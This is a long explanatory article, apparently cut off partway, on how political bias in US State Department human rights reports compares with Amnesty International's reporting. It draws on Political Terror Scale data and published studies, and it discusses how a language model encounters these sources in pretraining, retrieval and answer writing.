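# How language models should weight official sources with measurable political bias

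## What are official human rights reports, and where does a language model meet them?

Official human rights reports are accounts, written by governments or intergovernmental bodies, of how states treat the people under their control. The best known are the US State Department's annual *Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* (the Country Reports), which have a chapter on nearly every foreign country. Courts, legislators and scholars have long used them as reference works, and language models can draw on the same text when someone asks about abuses abroad. But the State Department is part of a government with allies and rivals, and its reports have political biases that researchers can measure. Using them therefore raises the problem of source weighting, which is how much a claim's origin should change the credence or prominence a model gives it.

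A user might ask a language model whether the government of El Salvador mistreats prisoners. In the executive summary of its chapter covering 2024, released in August 2025, the State Department wrote, "There were no credible reports of significant human rights abuses." The chapter also drops earlier references to poor prison conditions, according to the WBHM public radio story *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights*. Amnesty International, a nongovernmental organization (NGO) that investigates abuses worldwide, had documented arbitrary detention, overcrowded prisons, inhumane conditions and torture there, according to Other News' *The Incredible Disappearing Human Rights Reports*. The model can repeat the department's account, repeat Amnesty's, or report both, in which case it must also choose an order and a tone.

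### Why Congress wanted the reports, and who writes them

The Country Reports began with conditions on foreign aid. In 1974 Congress added Section 502B to the Foreign Assistance Act to withhold security assistance from governments engaged in "a consistent pattern of gross violations of internationally recognized human rights," and greatly strengthened it in 1976. Section 116, added in 1975, put a similar restriction on development aid. Both provisions required the Secretary of State to report to Congress each year on the countries receiving aid. A 1979 amendment extended the requirement to all other members of the United Nations, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025).

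This arrangement is awkward because the department that manages relations with a foreign government also writes the record on which Congress could cut that government's aid. The Congressional Research Service describes concern inside the department, in the first years, about publicly characterizing conditions in allied countries. Critics found those first reports thin and not objective enough. The reports then became broader and more accurate, and many observers came to treat them as authoritative. Still, the executive branch has seldom used them to restrict aid, and the department has never stated in them which governments, if any, meet the statutory standard.

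The Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor in Washington issues guidance each year, and embassy officers use it to write a first draft of each country chapter. Bureau staff edit the draft and refine it with the embassy and other State Department offices, and the Department of Labor may contribute on worker rights. In the usual timetable given by the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2024), guidance comes by July, drafts in September and October, and updates by the end of the year. The legal deadline is February 25, but the State Department has often released the reports in March or April, and it released the edition covering 2024 on August 12, 2025. No edition has a chapter on the United States, because the law requires reports only on foreign countries.

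Embassy officers gather material from foreign officials, international organizations, NGOs and local human rights defenders. For example, in the chapter on Yemen covering 2019, the State Department cited Amnesty for cases of child rape by militiamen and Human Rights Watch, another large NGO, for arrests and kidnappings by the Houthi rebels. When a Country Report and an NGO report agree, both may rely on the same investigation, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

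The reports may now draw on less of that outside evidence. In Amnesty International USA's *Rights Groups Raise Alarm Over Reports of State Department's Restriction* (2026), several organizations protested a reported instruction to drafters not to use civil society groups or media outlets that promote transgender rights, racial justice or diversity programs as sources. A reorganization in 2025 had already closed most of the bureau's offices, including most of those with officers who followed particular countries.

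Lawmakers, policymakers, academic researchers and people investigating asylum claims have frequently cited the reports, according to The Republic's *Trump administration calls out human rights records of some nations*. Freedom House, a US organization that rates political freedom around the world, says they are believed to be the most downloaded items on the State Department's website. The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies points out in *State Department Sabotages Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* (2025) that the reports play a key role in decisions on claims for protection from persecution or torture.

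The State Department also writes background papers for immigration courts, apparently separate from the Country Reports. The Associated Press' *State Department reports downplay the dangers in countries that asylum seekers are fleeing* (2026) compares one of these papers with the department's travel advisory. In the advisory, the department tells Americans to stay away from the Gracias a Dios region of Honduras because of murder, armed robbery and active terrorist groups, but in the court paper it calls the same region "a low-crime, functioning department." A model that trusted every State Department page equally would have to accept both descriptions.

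### How a written report becomes a number

The usual points of comparison are two NGO publications, Amnesty's *The State of the World's Human Rights* and Human Rights Watch's annual *World Report*. Amnesty launched its latest edition on April 21, 2026 (humanrightsdefenders.blog, 2026). Neither group has a foreign policy to protect, but both have mandates, donors and limited staff, and both are involved in the dispute over the Country Reports. In its *World Report 2026* (2026), Human Rights Watch accuses the Trump administration of having politicized them.

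There are too many such chapters to compare by eye, so political scientists turn them into scores. They most often use the Political Terror Scale (PTS), which grades state violence against persons from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. Michael Stohl and several graduate students at Purdue University started it in the early 1980s to test whether US aid was going to governments that violated human rights, according to Knoema's *Political Terror Scale*. The project scores each organization's reports separately. PTS-S is based only on the State Department's chapters and PTS-A only on Amnesty's, and both cover 1976 to 2024 in the downloadable dataset (Political Terror Scale, 2025). A third series, based on Human Rights Watch's reports, starts in 2013. Each score is dated by the year covered, which can differ from the year in the report's title. For example, Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2016* covers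 2015.

| Level | Conditions that the report describes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Secure rule of law; nobody in prison for their views; torture rare or exceptional |
| 2 | Some imprisonment for nonviolent politics, affecting few people; political murder rare |
| 3 | Extensive political imprisonment, or a recent history of it; killings and brutality may be common |
| 4 | Murder, disappearance and torture a common part of life, mainly for people active in politics or ideas |
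| 5 | The terror of level 4 extended to the whole population, with no limits on the leaders' methods |

Under *The Political Terror Scale (PTS) Codebook* (Haschke, 2025), coders count an allegation in a chapter only if it meets four conditions: the act happened in the year covered, it happened inside the country, an agent of the state or someone acting with the state's consent did it, and it violated physical integrity, as torture, killing and arbitrary detention do. In the State Department's chapter on Honduras covering 2019, for example, coders exclude gang violence inside prisons but count alleged abuse by prison officials. In every chapter, they exclude censorship, unfair trials and legally imposed executions.

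The coder then weighs what remains by severity, frequency, and how much of the population it threatens. Few chapters give counts, so the coder mostly infers frequency from the drafters' wording. In the codebook, "isolated" ranks near the bottom, "reports of" somewhat higher, "routinely" above that, and "widespread" or "systematic" at the top. An editor in Washington can therefore lower a country's score by changing "widespread torture" to "reports of torture", without deleting any incidents.

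At least two coders score each chapter separately. They agree about 80% of the time. When they disagree, they discuss the score, and a third coder breaks any deadlock. If a chapter could fit either of two levels, the country gets the lower one. The Political Terror Scale's *Documentation* also tells coders to ignore anything they know about the country from elsewhere and treat the reports as "accurate and complete," so any flaws in the reports carry over into the scores. The project's own *Missingness and Comparability of Scores* warns that a score represents human rights conditions as one organization reported them, not as they actually were.

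### Four things that a gap between reports can mean

If PTS-S is 2 and PTS-A is 4 for the same country and year, the two organizations did something differently. People tend to call all such gaps "bias," which conflates four problems with different remedies.

Random error has no consistent direction. For example, an embassy officer might miss a case one year and overstate one the next. When the Political Terror Scale project compared its two longest series, it found this pattern in most countries. The State Department's score was higher in some years and lower in others, and the differences averaged out near zero. More reports or more years of data will shrink this kind of error.

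Political bias is inaccuracy that varies with the reporter's political interests, and more data will not reduce it. In the same comparison of State Department and Amnesty scores, one organization's scores were consistently harsher for a substantial number of countries, and the pattern partly matched US alliances and rivalries. Averaging the two scores would leave half of the bias in place. Readers also can't tell from the gap alone which organization is inaccurate, since either a lenient State Department or a severe Amnesty could produce it.

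Omission biases a report by leaving a subject out. Every sentence can still be true, so a line-by-line fact-check might find nothing to correct. About a tenth of the chapter on the United Arab Emirates covering 2023 dealt with women's rights, including weak enforcement of laws against rape and discriminatory marriage law. Opinio Juris' *The Trump Administration's Subversion of the State Department's Human Rights Reporting* (2025) found that the chapter covering 2024 kept only one sentence on the subject, which said there were "no reports of coerced abortion or involuntary sterilization." Omission does harm when readers assume that abuses the report leaves out did not happen. In Common Dreams' *Report Details How Trump Downplays, Ignores Grave Human Rights Violations* (2020), Liz Williams of the Asylum Research Centre warned that such gaps in five earlier country chapters could lead to the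 dismissal of certain asylum claims. The PTS does not correct for omissions. Discriminatory marriage law is outside its scope, and when a chapter leaves out torture, coders must assume the chapter is complete, so they will score the country as if no torture occurred.

When a reporting standard changes, the reporter looks for different things, in principle in every country at once. For decades the State Department added topics, including threats against human rights defenders and transnational repression, meaning a government's pursuit of its critics abroad. The edition covering 2024 instead dropped dedicated discussion of fair trials, privacy and freedom of movement, which the department presented as closer adherence to the statute. After a change like this, a country can look better or worse even if its conduct stays the same. NGOs face the same problem. Some scholars argue that Amnesty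 needs bad news to attract members and donations, which gives it a reason to turn to new kinds of violation as old ones decline.

A single cut can belong under more than one of these headings. If every chapter lost its section on women's rights, the standard changed, and a reader who knows this can avoid treating the missing section as evidence about conditions in any one country. If chapters on friendly governments lost more than the rest, political interests determined what was cut. The sentence on El Salvador is harder to attribute to a shorter format, because it makes a claim about the evidence that the format did not require.

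### Three points at which a model can weight a source

A language model can encounter official human rights reports during pretraining, during retrieval and while composing its answer. A report gets some weight at each stage, even if nobody at the company that built the model decided how much.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of documents. A training program repeatedly shows the model a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next fragment with the real one, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. How much weight State Department reports get depends on which websites the developer keeps and how many copies of a text remain after duplicates are removed, so nobody has to enter a trust rating for the department.

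The Country Reports do well by that measure. A page on the document site of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, *United States Department of State* (2022), puts them at 5,000 pages on 196 countries. Federal documents have no copyright under US law, and chapters are available on UNHCR's site and the asylum database ecoi.net as well as the State Department's own website. Ecoi.net announced its copies in *USDOS publishes annual report on human rights for 2024* (2025). Many large training collections probably contain the reports, though developers seldom publish the lists that would confirm it.

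A language model mostly retains a blend of its pretraining sources. It can keep a claim without the author or year, so it may present a State Department finding from one decade as simply true of the country. Pretraining text also ends at a cutoff date, so a model whose text ended in the spring of 2025 could have learned from the fuller chapters on El Salvador from earlier years but not from the shortened one.

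Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question and adding them to the model's input. A search program typically cuts documents into passages, compares each with the question (by shared words, or by numerical codes that stand for meaning), and adds only the few best matches. This doesn't change the model's internal numbers. The weight a source gets at this stage depends on what the search index holds and how the program ranks it, for instance whether it favors government domains or recent pages, because low-ranked passages never reach the model.

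Omissions are a particular problem for retrieval because a search program can't return a passage that doesn't exist. The State Department chapter covering 2024 contains little about Salvadoran prisons, so a search on that subject might return an older chapter that does discuss them, an NGO report, or the summary line about no credible reports. Each could lead to a different answer, so the search ranking strongly influences the answer before the model starts writing.

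A language model last meets these reports when it writes its answer. If its input contains both the State Department's summary line and Amnesty's findings, it could state as fact that no credible reports of abuse exist. It could write only that the department found none while Amnesty documented torture. Or it could add that the department cut back its reports that year and removed the material on prison conditions, which lets the user judge how much weight to give the lack of abuses in the official report. The retrieved text is the same in all three cases, but the attribution, order and confidence differ. Pretraining can also affect this step, because the model's associations with the words "State Department" may change how it handles a passage under that name.

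Researchers can measure a model's source preference by keeping a claim the same, changing only the named source, and recording how the model's answer shifts. Most such experiments have used state-controlled media or invented outlets, so their results apply to human rights reports only by analogy.

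## How far do government and NGO reports disagree, and about which countries?

The State Department and Amnesty usually give similar accounts of the same country. On the five-point PTS, their scores match more than half the time and seldom differ by more than one level. Some of the disagreements look systematic, though. During the Cold War, the department tended to be milder than Amnesty about governments that sided with the United States, and for some countries one of the two was harsher on average over several decades.

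### How often the scores differ

In *How Are These Pictures Different?* (2001), Steven Poe, Sabine Carey and Tanya Vazquez compared the State Department's and Amnesty's scores for each country and year from 1976 to 1995. The scores matched in about 55% of cases, and the State Department's were milder by about a fifth of a level on average. The department's reports favored US allies and trading partners, as Barnes (2019) recounts in *What Matters When Writing Wrongs*.

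Researchers separate bias from conduct mainly by taking the difference between the State Department's and Amnesty's scores for a country. If a government starts killing its opponents, both organizations should report worse conditions, so both scores rise and the difference stays the same. The State Department's score alone can't separate bias from conduct, because an ally might get a good score for good behavior. But the difference can also have nonpolitical causes. An embassy may have access to places that Amnesty's researchers can't reach, and the two organizations may judge the same evidence differently.

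The Political Terror Scale project extended the comparison to 2012, using the 4,853 country-years (one country in one year) that have both an Amnesty and a State Department score. The two scores were identical in 58% of them, one level apart in about 39%, and further apart in about 3%, or roughly 150 country-years. Amnesty's score was harsher in a quarter of all country-years, and the State Department's was harsher in 17%.

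A one-level gap can separate a country where political murder is rare from one where killings may be common. But coding probably accounts for some of these gaps. Coders sometimes score the same chapter differently, so PTS-S and PTS-A would sometimes differ even if the two organizations published identical text. Gaps of two levels or more are harder to attribute to coding.

Until about 1990, the State Department's average score was consistently milder than Amnesty's. Disagreement peaked in 1978, when the two scores matched in only 25% of cases. After about 1990 the averages converged, and by the end of the period the department's was slightly harsher. Yet the scores still differed in roughly 40% of cases each year. The averages converged partly because disagreements in opposite directions had begun to cancel out, so comparing only the averages would make the two organizations seem to agree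 more than they did.

Some of the early disagreement may come from the choice of countries. Before 1980, the department wrote chapters only on countries that received or might receive US aid, and it had reason to protect their governments. Amnesty is less likely to cover small or rich countries. The comparison includes only countries that both organizations wrote about, so it can't show how the department treats the rest.

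### What happened when allies became more or less useful

If politics causes the gap, the gap should change when a country's value to Washington changes. The end of the Cold War offered a test, because the United States no longer had to compete with the Soviet Union for the loyalty of smaller countries. In *The Strategic Determinants of U.S. Human Rights Reporting*, the economists Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott (2009) compared State Department and Amnesty reports on US allies and other countries before and after the Cold War ended. They counted a country as closer to the United States the more often it voted with Washington in the UN General Assembly on resolutions where the two superpowers disagreed (described in a 2010 early version of their later paper, *Government Distortion in Independently Owned Media*).

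The method, called difference-in-differences, takes two subtractions. Suppose that during the Cold War the department scored allies 0.5 levels milder than Amnesty did and scored other countries 0.1 levels milder, and that afterward both gaps fell to zero. The allies' gap shrank by 0.5 and the other countries' gap by 0.1. The difference, 0.4 levels, would be the estimated effect of being a Cold War ally. (These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic.)

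The calculation removes two rival explanations. If allies always had larger US embassies, for example, that would affect the gap both during and after the Cold War, so it would drop out. Stricter guidance to every embassy would also drop out, because it would affect allies and other countries alike. Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott found that being a US ally during the Cold War significantly improved a country's State Department reports relative to Amnesty's.

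The paper rightly puts "bias" in quotation marks, because the gap between the government and Amnesty reports would have changed in the same way if Amnesty had been unusually hard on US allies during the Cold War and less so afterwards.

In the published version of *Government Distortion in Independently Owned Media* (2017), Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott address this problem by using membership of the UN Security Council, which should make a country more valuable to Washington for a short time without changing how it treats its people. Ten of the Council's 15 seats rotate among countries that serve two-year terms, and five change hands each year. A friendly government with a seat can vote on binding resolutions, including those on sanctions and the use of force.

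When countries joined the Council, the State Department's reports became milder for close US allies relative to countries that usually voted against the United States. Amnesty's reports showed no similar shift, and neither did several other indicators of human rights conduct and the quality of institutions. If the allies had started to behave better, Amnesty's reports should have become milder too. So the State Department changed its reporting, and the change followed the country's political value. This is the best evidence in the literature that politics changes what the department writes, although it doesn't establish that Amnesty's description was right to begin with.

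The paper mainly studied the press, which showed the same pattern. In five large US newspapers, Security Council membership reduced the number of articles about abuses by close allies and increased the number about abuses by countries that were not allied. The researchers found the newspaper effect only under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, from 1981 to 1992, and attribute it to government pressure. In the Reagan years, an office inside the State Department monitored news reports, confronted editors and rewarded cooperative journalists with access. Newspapers from that period are therefore not a fully independent check on the Country Reports, for a person or for a language model that learned from both.

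Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott give Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as an example of how quickly official language could change. In 1983, despite repeated criticism of abuses under Zaire's president, Mobutu Sese Seko, Reagan publicly called him a "voice of good sense and good will." As soon as the Cold War ended, the State Department started criticizing abuses by Mobutu's government, and in 1993 Washington refused him a visa.

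### Governments that hire lobbyists

A government can also try to improve its own chapter by hiring lobbyists. US law requires firms that lobby for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department and disclose their contracts. Political scientists matched these filings with PTS scores for 1976 to 2012 and tested whether a government that hired more lobbyists was more likely to get a milder score from the State Department than from Amnesty the next year.

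A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of lobbying contracts raised the probability of a more favorable State Department score by almost 25%. The same increase in lobbying spending raised it by about 15%. All but nine of the 132 countries in the main analysis hired lobbyists at some point during the period.

The analysis compared each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries couldn't produce the result. It also adjusted for Amnesty's latest score, US aid, type of government and the size of the economy. A second version predicted the State Department's score directly instead of comparing the two organizations, with Amnesty's score as one of the controls. More lobbying was again associated with better scores, but only by about 5%.

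In 1995, Chad's government paid a lobbying firm about $96,000 in connection with its president's visit to the United Nations, and the firm arranged meetings with US officials, business leaders, journalists and human rights groups. Chad's PTS score based on State Department reports had been 4 for many years but fell to 2 for 1996, while its score based on Amnesty's reports stayed at 4. The State Department wrote that human rights groups had reported "only scattered abuses by the military in 1996," while Amnesty called torture widespread. PTS coders rely on such wording to judge how common an abuse is.

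Nobody has shown that the meetings changed the chapter. The department credited a new minister in charge of the armies with serious efforts to reduce abuse, and a government that starts reforms might well hire a firm to publicize them. Adjusting for Amnesty's score would rule out the reforms as an explanation only if Amnesty noticed them as quickly as the embassy did. The lobbying result is weaker evidence of bias than the Security Council result because governments choose when to hire lobbyists.

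In the same analysis, countries that were more democratic or received more US economic aid were more likely to get a milder score from the State Department than from Amnesty. A formal military alliance with the United States made little difference. Countries that traded more with the United States were treated slightly less favorably by the State Department, the opposite of what Poe, Carey and Vazquez had found.

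The result for alliances seems to contradict Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott, but the two analyses define an ally differently. Few countries signed or left a defense treaty with the United States in those decades, so a method that compares each country with itself has few changes to measure. Treaties also leave out some close partners. Neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia had a mutual defense treaty with the United States in this period, and Amnesty consistently judged both more harshly than the State Department did. The evidence on trade is mixed.

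### What auditors found in the chapters

Reading a chapter can show how its drafter made it milder, which a score can't. For *Human Rights* (1990), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, visited nine US embassies and examined 11 chapters, on the nine host countries plus Afghanistan and El Salvador. GAO chose six of the embassies because of allegations that the State Department understated abuses in those countries to serve other policy goals.

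For earlier years, the auditors largely agreed with the critics. In chapters covering 1987 and 1988, the State Department had excused the governments of El Salvador, Guatemala and the Philippines by pointing to their promises of reform or their lack of resources. The chapter on the Philippines covering 1988, for example, emphasized the government's intention to respect human rights although abuses continued. Embassy officials in Guatemala admitted that the department had gone easy on the country's new democratic government in the hope that it would keep its promises. When the government didn't keep them, the department took a much harsher tone in the chapter covering 1989.

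The department's chapter on Guatemala covering 1988 also shows how a small choice of words can affect a score. It attributed the massacre of 22 villagers at El Aguacate to unknown persons. Local human rights groups blamed the army, but embassy officials thought the evidence was inconclusive. Because the chapter didn't link the killings to the state, PTS coders would have had to leave out all 22 deaths. Demanding strong proof becomes political bias if the department demands more of it when the accused army belongs to a friendly government. Human Rights Watch and the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights, another US group, alleged that the department did apply different standards of evidence to different countries.

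The auditors judged 10 of the 11 chapters covering 1989 to be accurate. The exception was Afghanistan, where the department severely criticized the Soviet-backed government but played down abuses by the US-supported rebels, the mujahidin. In November 1988, the rebels massacred a government garrison. The killings were well documented, but the chapters covering 1988 and 1989 both omitted them. The official who drafted the first chapter thought they had happened too late in the year to include, and the official who drafted the second left them out because they had happened in 1988.

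The PTS comparisons would not capture this omission, because the killers were rebels and the PTS scores only state violence. A State Department chapter can leave out abuses by a rebel group that Washington supports without changing the PTS-S score. For countries with civil wars, the gap between PTS-S and PTS-A may therefore understate how much the State Department and Amnesty disagree.

In 3 of the 11 cases, the embassy's draft tended to excuse a friendly government's abuses, and reviewers in Washington removed the excuses. So at least some of the leniency began with the diplomats who had to work with that government. Other mistakes had no obvious political cause. In the chapter on Pakistan covering 1989, the department wrote that no sentence of flogging under certain Islamic laws had been carried out that year, but the first was carried out in December. Embassy staff said they could have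 corrected the error if Washington had sent them the final draft.

GAO's favorable verdict on the chapters covering 1989 fits the change in the PTS averages around 1990, but it isn't fully independent support. The auditors relied on documents and on interviews with embassy officials and human rights groups, including Amnesty, and collected no data of their own on abuses. They also examined only 11 of the 169 chapters.

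### Why chapters on allies give more space to the worst abuses

In *The Politics of Scrutiny in Human Rights Monitoring*, Benjamin Bagozzi and Daniel Berliner reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with these findings. They used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to appear together and estimates how much of each document concerns each group. One group might contain words about killings and disappearances, and another words about trade unions. They found that the president's party had no systematic effect on the mix of topics in the Country Reports, and that chapters on US allies gave more attention to violations of physical integrity, such as torture and killing, than chapters on other countries.

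The State Department writes more about torture in friendly countries, but it could still be protecting their governments, because the amount of space a chapter gives to a subject is different from how severely it judges the government. The chapters on Guatemala and the Philippines discussed abuses and then excused them, and the excuses took up space too. The chapter on Chad covering 1996 discussed military abuse mostly to describe how the government was reducing it. A topic model could count all these passages as attention to physical integrity, while a PTS coder would read them as signs of a milder situation.

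Topic models also measure the share of a document that each topic takes up. If the department's chapter on a Communist state covers censorship, travel bans and one-party elections at length, killings will make up a smaller share of the chapter, even if the department describes them as fully as it would for an ally. Chapters on allies might devote a larger share to torture partly because they have less to cover on other subjects.

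Finally, Bagozzi and Berliner compared State Department chapters with one another, not with Amnesty's reports. Some US allies committed terrible abuses, so a long passage about killings in El Salvador might simply reflect the killings. Statistical controls for a government's conduct can reduce this problem, but they depend on other measures that may also contain errors.

The results are compatible. Together they suggest that the department tended to help its allies by softening its descriptions of torture, and seldom by ignoring torture altogether. It used words such as "scattered," gave credit for promised reforms, or raised doubt about who was responsible. This bias is difficult to detect by checking which subjects a chapter mentions, and a language model that looked only for a section on torture would probably miss it.

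The evidence on presidents' influence is less settled. Poe, Carey and Vazquez thought that a president's ideology might have influenced the reports through the officials who prepared them. In an undergraduate paper, Barnes analyzed 7,467 chapters from 1977 to 2017 and found that the effects of party and administration on their content varied. Larger State Department budgets and changing international norms were more consistently associated with longer and broader chapters.

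Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott found a difference between the parties during the Cold War in newspaper coverage, but not in the Country Reports. The difference also disappeared under George W. Bush, another Republican. Jimmy Carter was the only Democratic president between the first reports and the end of the Cold War, so it is hard to separate a Republican effect from an effect of the Cold War's last decade. A model would have little reason to adjust its trust in the reports based on the president's party alone.

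### The countries where one source is consistently harsher

Across all 4,853 country-years, the average gap is small. Amnesty's report is harsher in 25% of them and the State Department's in 17%, so if every disagreement were one level, Amnesty would be harsher by an average of 0.08 levels. The few larger gaps can't change that by much. But an average near zero could mean either that the gap is small for every country or that large gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

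The Political Terror Scale project therefore calculated the average difference for each of 178 countries. Most averages were close to zero, but the project gives these examples of countries where one organization was harsher on average over the years for which both had scores:

| Harsher on average, 1976–2012 | Countries |
|---|---|
| State Department | Angola, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Mozambique, Nicaragua, Russia, Turkmenistan, Vietnam |
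| Amnesty | Colombia, Israel, Saudi Arabia, West Germany |

The project identified these countries with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between two sets of scores is larger than their year-to-year variation would explain. The project left out countries with fewer than five pairs of scores. A difference that passes the test is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still be small.

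The project used 90% confidence intervals, so about one test in ten would find a difference by chance even if neither organization were biased. With 178 countries, that could mean as many as 18 false positives. But chance alone wouldn't split the countries by Cold War alignment. Angola, Mozambique, Nicaragua and Vietnam all had Soviet-backed governments for at least part of the period, while the four countries on Amnesty's side were all US partners. The table gives only examples, though, and examples chosen to fit a pattern can make it look neater than it is.

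Six countries might have appeared on the same sides of the table even if the State Department had treated them no differently from other countries at the time, because each has scores from only one period. Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan became independent in 1991, so their scores come from years when the department's average had matched or passed Amnesty's. All of West Germany's scores come from the earlier period, when Amnesty was harsher on average. Rivalry is an especially poor explanation for Georgia's place, since it became a close US partner in the 2000s. Countries with scores from before and after 1990 provide better evidence, such as Israel, Saudi Arabia and Colombia on one side of the table and Angola, Nicaragua and Vietnam on the other.

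The project's comparison ends in 2012, so it can't show whether those gaps have lasted. Amnesty has kept complaining about one of them. In Amnesty International USA's *State Department Reports Perpetuate Double Standards* (2023), the group's director, Paul O'Brien, accused the Biden administration of failing to call out abuses by key security partners and gave the department's reporting on Israel and the Palestinian territories as an example. His criticism comes from one side of the disagreement and doesn't measure the gap, but it is consistent with the older scores.

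The gap between State Department and Amnesty scores varies by country, so the average gap is of limited use for correcting individual scores. If a reader made every State Department score slightly harsher to offset the average gap, the correction would probably be too small for Israel. It would add an error for most countries, where the two sources had no consistent difference. It would move Nicaragua's score further from Amnesty's, because the State Department was already the harsher source there.

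## When the reports disagree, which one is wrong?

The gap between a State Department score and an Amnesty score doesn't reveal which organization made the mistake. To see why, treat each score as the true level of state violence plus two kinds of error:

State Department score = truth + State Department bias + random error

Amnesty score = truth + Amnesty bias + random error

Subtracting one organization's scores from the other's cancels out the true level and leaves only the difference between their biases, plus random error. If the department's score is 3 and Amnesty's is 4, the true level could be 5, which would make both scores too low. When the scores match, both organizations might be making the same error.

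Governments hide torture and killings, so nobody can measure them directly. Deciding which report is wrong therefore requires evidence beyond the scores, either about how each organization works or about what happened in the country. The State Department has an obvious motive to protect allies, but Amnesty has its own motives too.

### Which countries Amnesty writes about

Amnesty writes most about countries that are both abusive and prominent. Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005), in *Transnational Information Politics*, counted 10,075 background reports and 3,208 press releases that Amnesty issued on individual countries from 1986 to 2000. They tried to predict the numbers for 148 countries from the level of state violence and other factors, such as the size of the economy, US military aid and press coverage.

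With the other factors held constant, Amnesty published about 25% more background reports and 80% more press releases for each additional level of violence on the PTS. The results were similar with scores based on the State Department's chapters, so Amnesty wasn't only responding to its own judgments.

A country's prominence also affected how much Amnesty wrote about it. Amnesty issued more press releases about countries with larger economies, and each additional article per magazine in *The Economist* and *Newsweek* about a country's abuses was associated with about 24% more press releases. South Korea was the subject of 305 background reports, the sixth-highest total. North Korea, the only country with the worst possible average score, didn't make the top ten. Access probably explains part of the difference, because background reports require research inside the country. Only one of the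 period's ten deadliest armed conflicts, Rwanda's, was in a country on either of Amnesty's top-ten lists.

Staff at Amnesty and Human Rights Watch gave Ron and colleagues several reasons for the pattern. Powerful governments set an example for others, and criticizing rich Western countries helps answer the charge that human rights groups single out poor ones. Prominent cases also bring in donations, some of which pay for work on less visible countries. Some staff disliked the result. One complained that Amnesty was following "the media circus," and said its work on Afghanistan shrank when Western reporters left.

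This evidence doesn't show that Amnesty exaggerates. All 349 of its background reports on the United States could be accurate. The PTS is also partly protected from Amnesty's uneven coverage, because its coders use the annual report, which has an entry in a similar format for each country it covers. But if a language model were trained on everything Amnesty published in those years, its training data would contain far more about Israel than about Burundi, even though Burundi was among the countries with the worst scores.

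Adding a second NGO wouldn't do much to correct this. Eight of the ten countries that Human Rights Watch covered most in the 1990s were also on Amnesty's top-ten lists. *When do opportunities become trade-offs for social movement organizations?* (Rodgers, 2009) found that both groups had adapted their organizations and advocacy to what the global media wanted. The imbalance extends beyond these two groups. *The Politics of Naming and Shaming* (Park, 2015) analyzed nearly 40,000 reports from more than 90 groups and found that some governments with fairly good records drew frequent criticism while some with bad records drew little.

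Amnesty's scores are harsher than the State Department's for some US partners, but closer investigation of countries that receive US aid is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Closer investigation would find more abuse, and Ron and colleagues did find that Amnesty published more background reports on countries that received more US military aid. But doubling the aid went with only about 3% to 4% more reports, and the result changed with the statistical method.

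### Does Amnesty need bad news?

Some scholars think human rights NGOs exaggerate abuses because bad news attracts members and donations. Mulesky goes further in *Fact Checkers Exposed Trump but also Exposed Human Rights Reporting*, arguing that donors give mainly to be seen as people who care about victims, a benefit they get whether or not the statistics are right. By this argument, an NGO that took months to check a figure would gain little and might publish too late for news coverage. Mulesky also interviewed former senior Amnesty staff, some of whom trusted the State Department's country reports more than Amnesty's research and called them "more systematic, consistent, and balanced."

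Mulesky's main example is a figure that Amnesty published in 2010. Amnesty said it was widely believed that "as many as six in 10 migrant women and girls are raped" on the journey through Mexico. A *Washington Post* fact-checker followed the footnotes. Amnesty had cited a 2002 report for the UN Population Fund, which cited a 1998 book. According to the book, 60% of the women had some sexual experience on the way, "from rape or coerced sexual relations, to a lover." One of the book's authors thought the number came from a 1995 study, but that study didn't discuss sexual violence against migrants. A US senator later repeated the figure at a hearing as Amnesty's own estimate.

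Official sources also make this kind of mistake. In a 2016 report, the United Nations put the share of Liberian women and girls raped during the civil war at between 61.4% and 77.4%. *Were 75 percent of Liberian women and girls raped?* (Cohen and Hoover Green, 2016) traced the claim to a World Health Organization survey of 412 women. The survey included only survivors of sexual or gender-based violence, about three-quarters of whom said they had been raped. In a national household survey, about 18% of women reported sexual violence of any kind in their lifetimes. That rate is very high, and probably an undercount, but it is far below 75%. According to Mulesky, Amnesty repeated the figure too.

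These examples show that advocates can pass on false numbers when the numbers suit them. They tell us less about Amnesty's country scores, because both figures come from work on a single theme, and many of the rapists in both cases would have been criminals or rebels, whose violence the PTS excludes.

Hill, Moore and Mukherjee (2013), in *Information Politics Versus Organizational Incentives*, tested more directly whether Amnesty exaggerates its allegations against governments. They reasoned that heavy news coverage pushes Amnesty to comment even when its information is poor. Its information should be better where there are more local human rights groups, and where leaders need the support of a larger share of the people who help choose them. Nobody can observe exaggeration directly, so they used a statistical model to estimate its probability under these conditions. The results supported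 their predictions, but also suggested that Amnesty seldom exaggerated.

The political science blog Duck of Minerva cited this finding against the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton's claim that there is "no such thing as objective information about human rights abuse." The finding is too weak to refute her claim, because Hill and colleagues inferred exaggeration from a pattern in the allegations, without a list of true and false ones to check against. If Amnesty overstated abuse everywhere by the same amount, a model based on differences between countries might not detect it.

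The trend in the scores also counts somewhat against the fundraising argument. If Amnesty had increasingly needed bad news, its average score should have diverged from the State Department's, but the two averages converged after about 1990. The department might have become stricter for reasons of its own, but there is no sign that Amnesty inflated its scores while the department's held steady.

Israel remains a hard case. It is a close US partner, which gives the State Department a reason to judge it mildly. But it was also the subject of more Amnesty press releases from 1986 to 2000 than any country except the United States, and it gets heavy news coverage, which Hill and colleagues expected to tempt Amnesty most to exaggerate. Either bias would make Amnesty's score the harsher one, so the gap between the scores doesn't show which bias caused it.

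### When better monitoring makes a country look worse

A country's score can also get worse because people are learning more about abuses there. *Information Effects and Human Rights Data* (Clark and Sikkink, 2010) calls this an information effect. Since the 1970s, human rights groups have multiplied, and both Amnesty and the State Department have hired more staff and covered more kinds of abuse. A government whose behavior hasn't changed may therefore get a longer and grimmer report.

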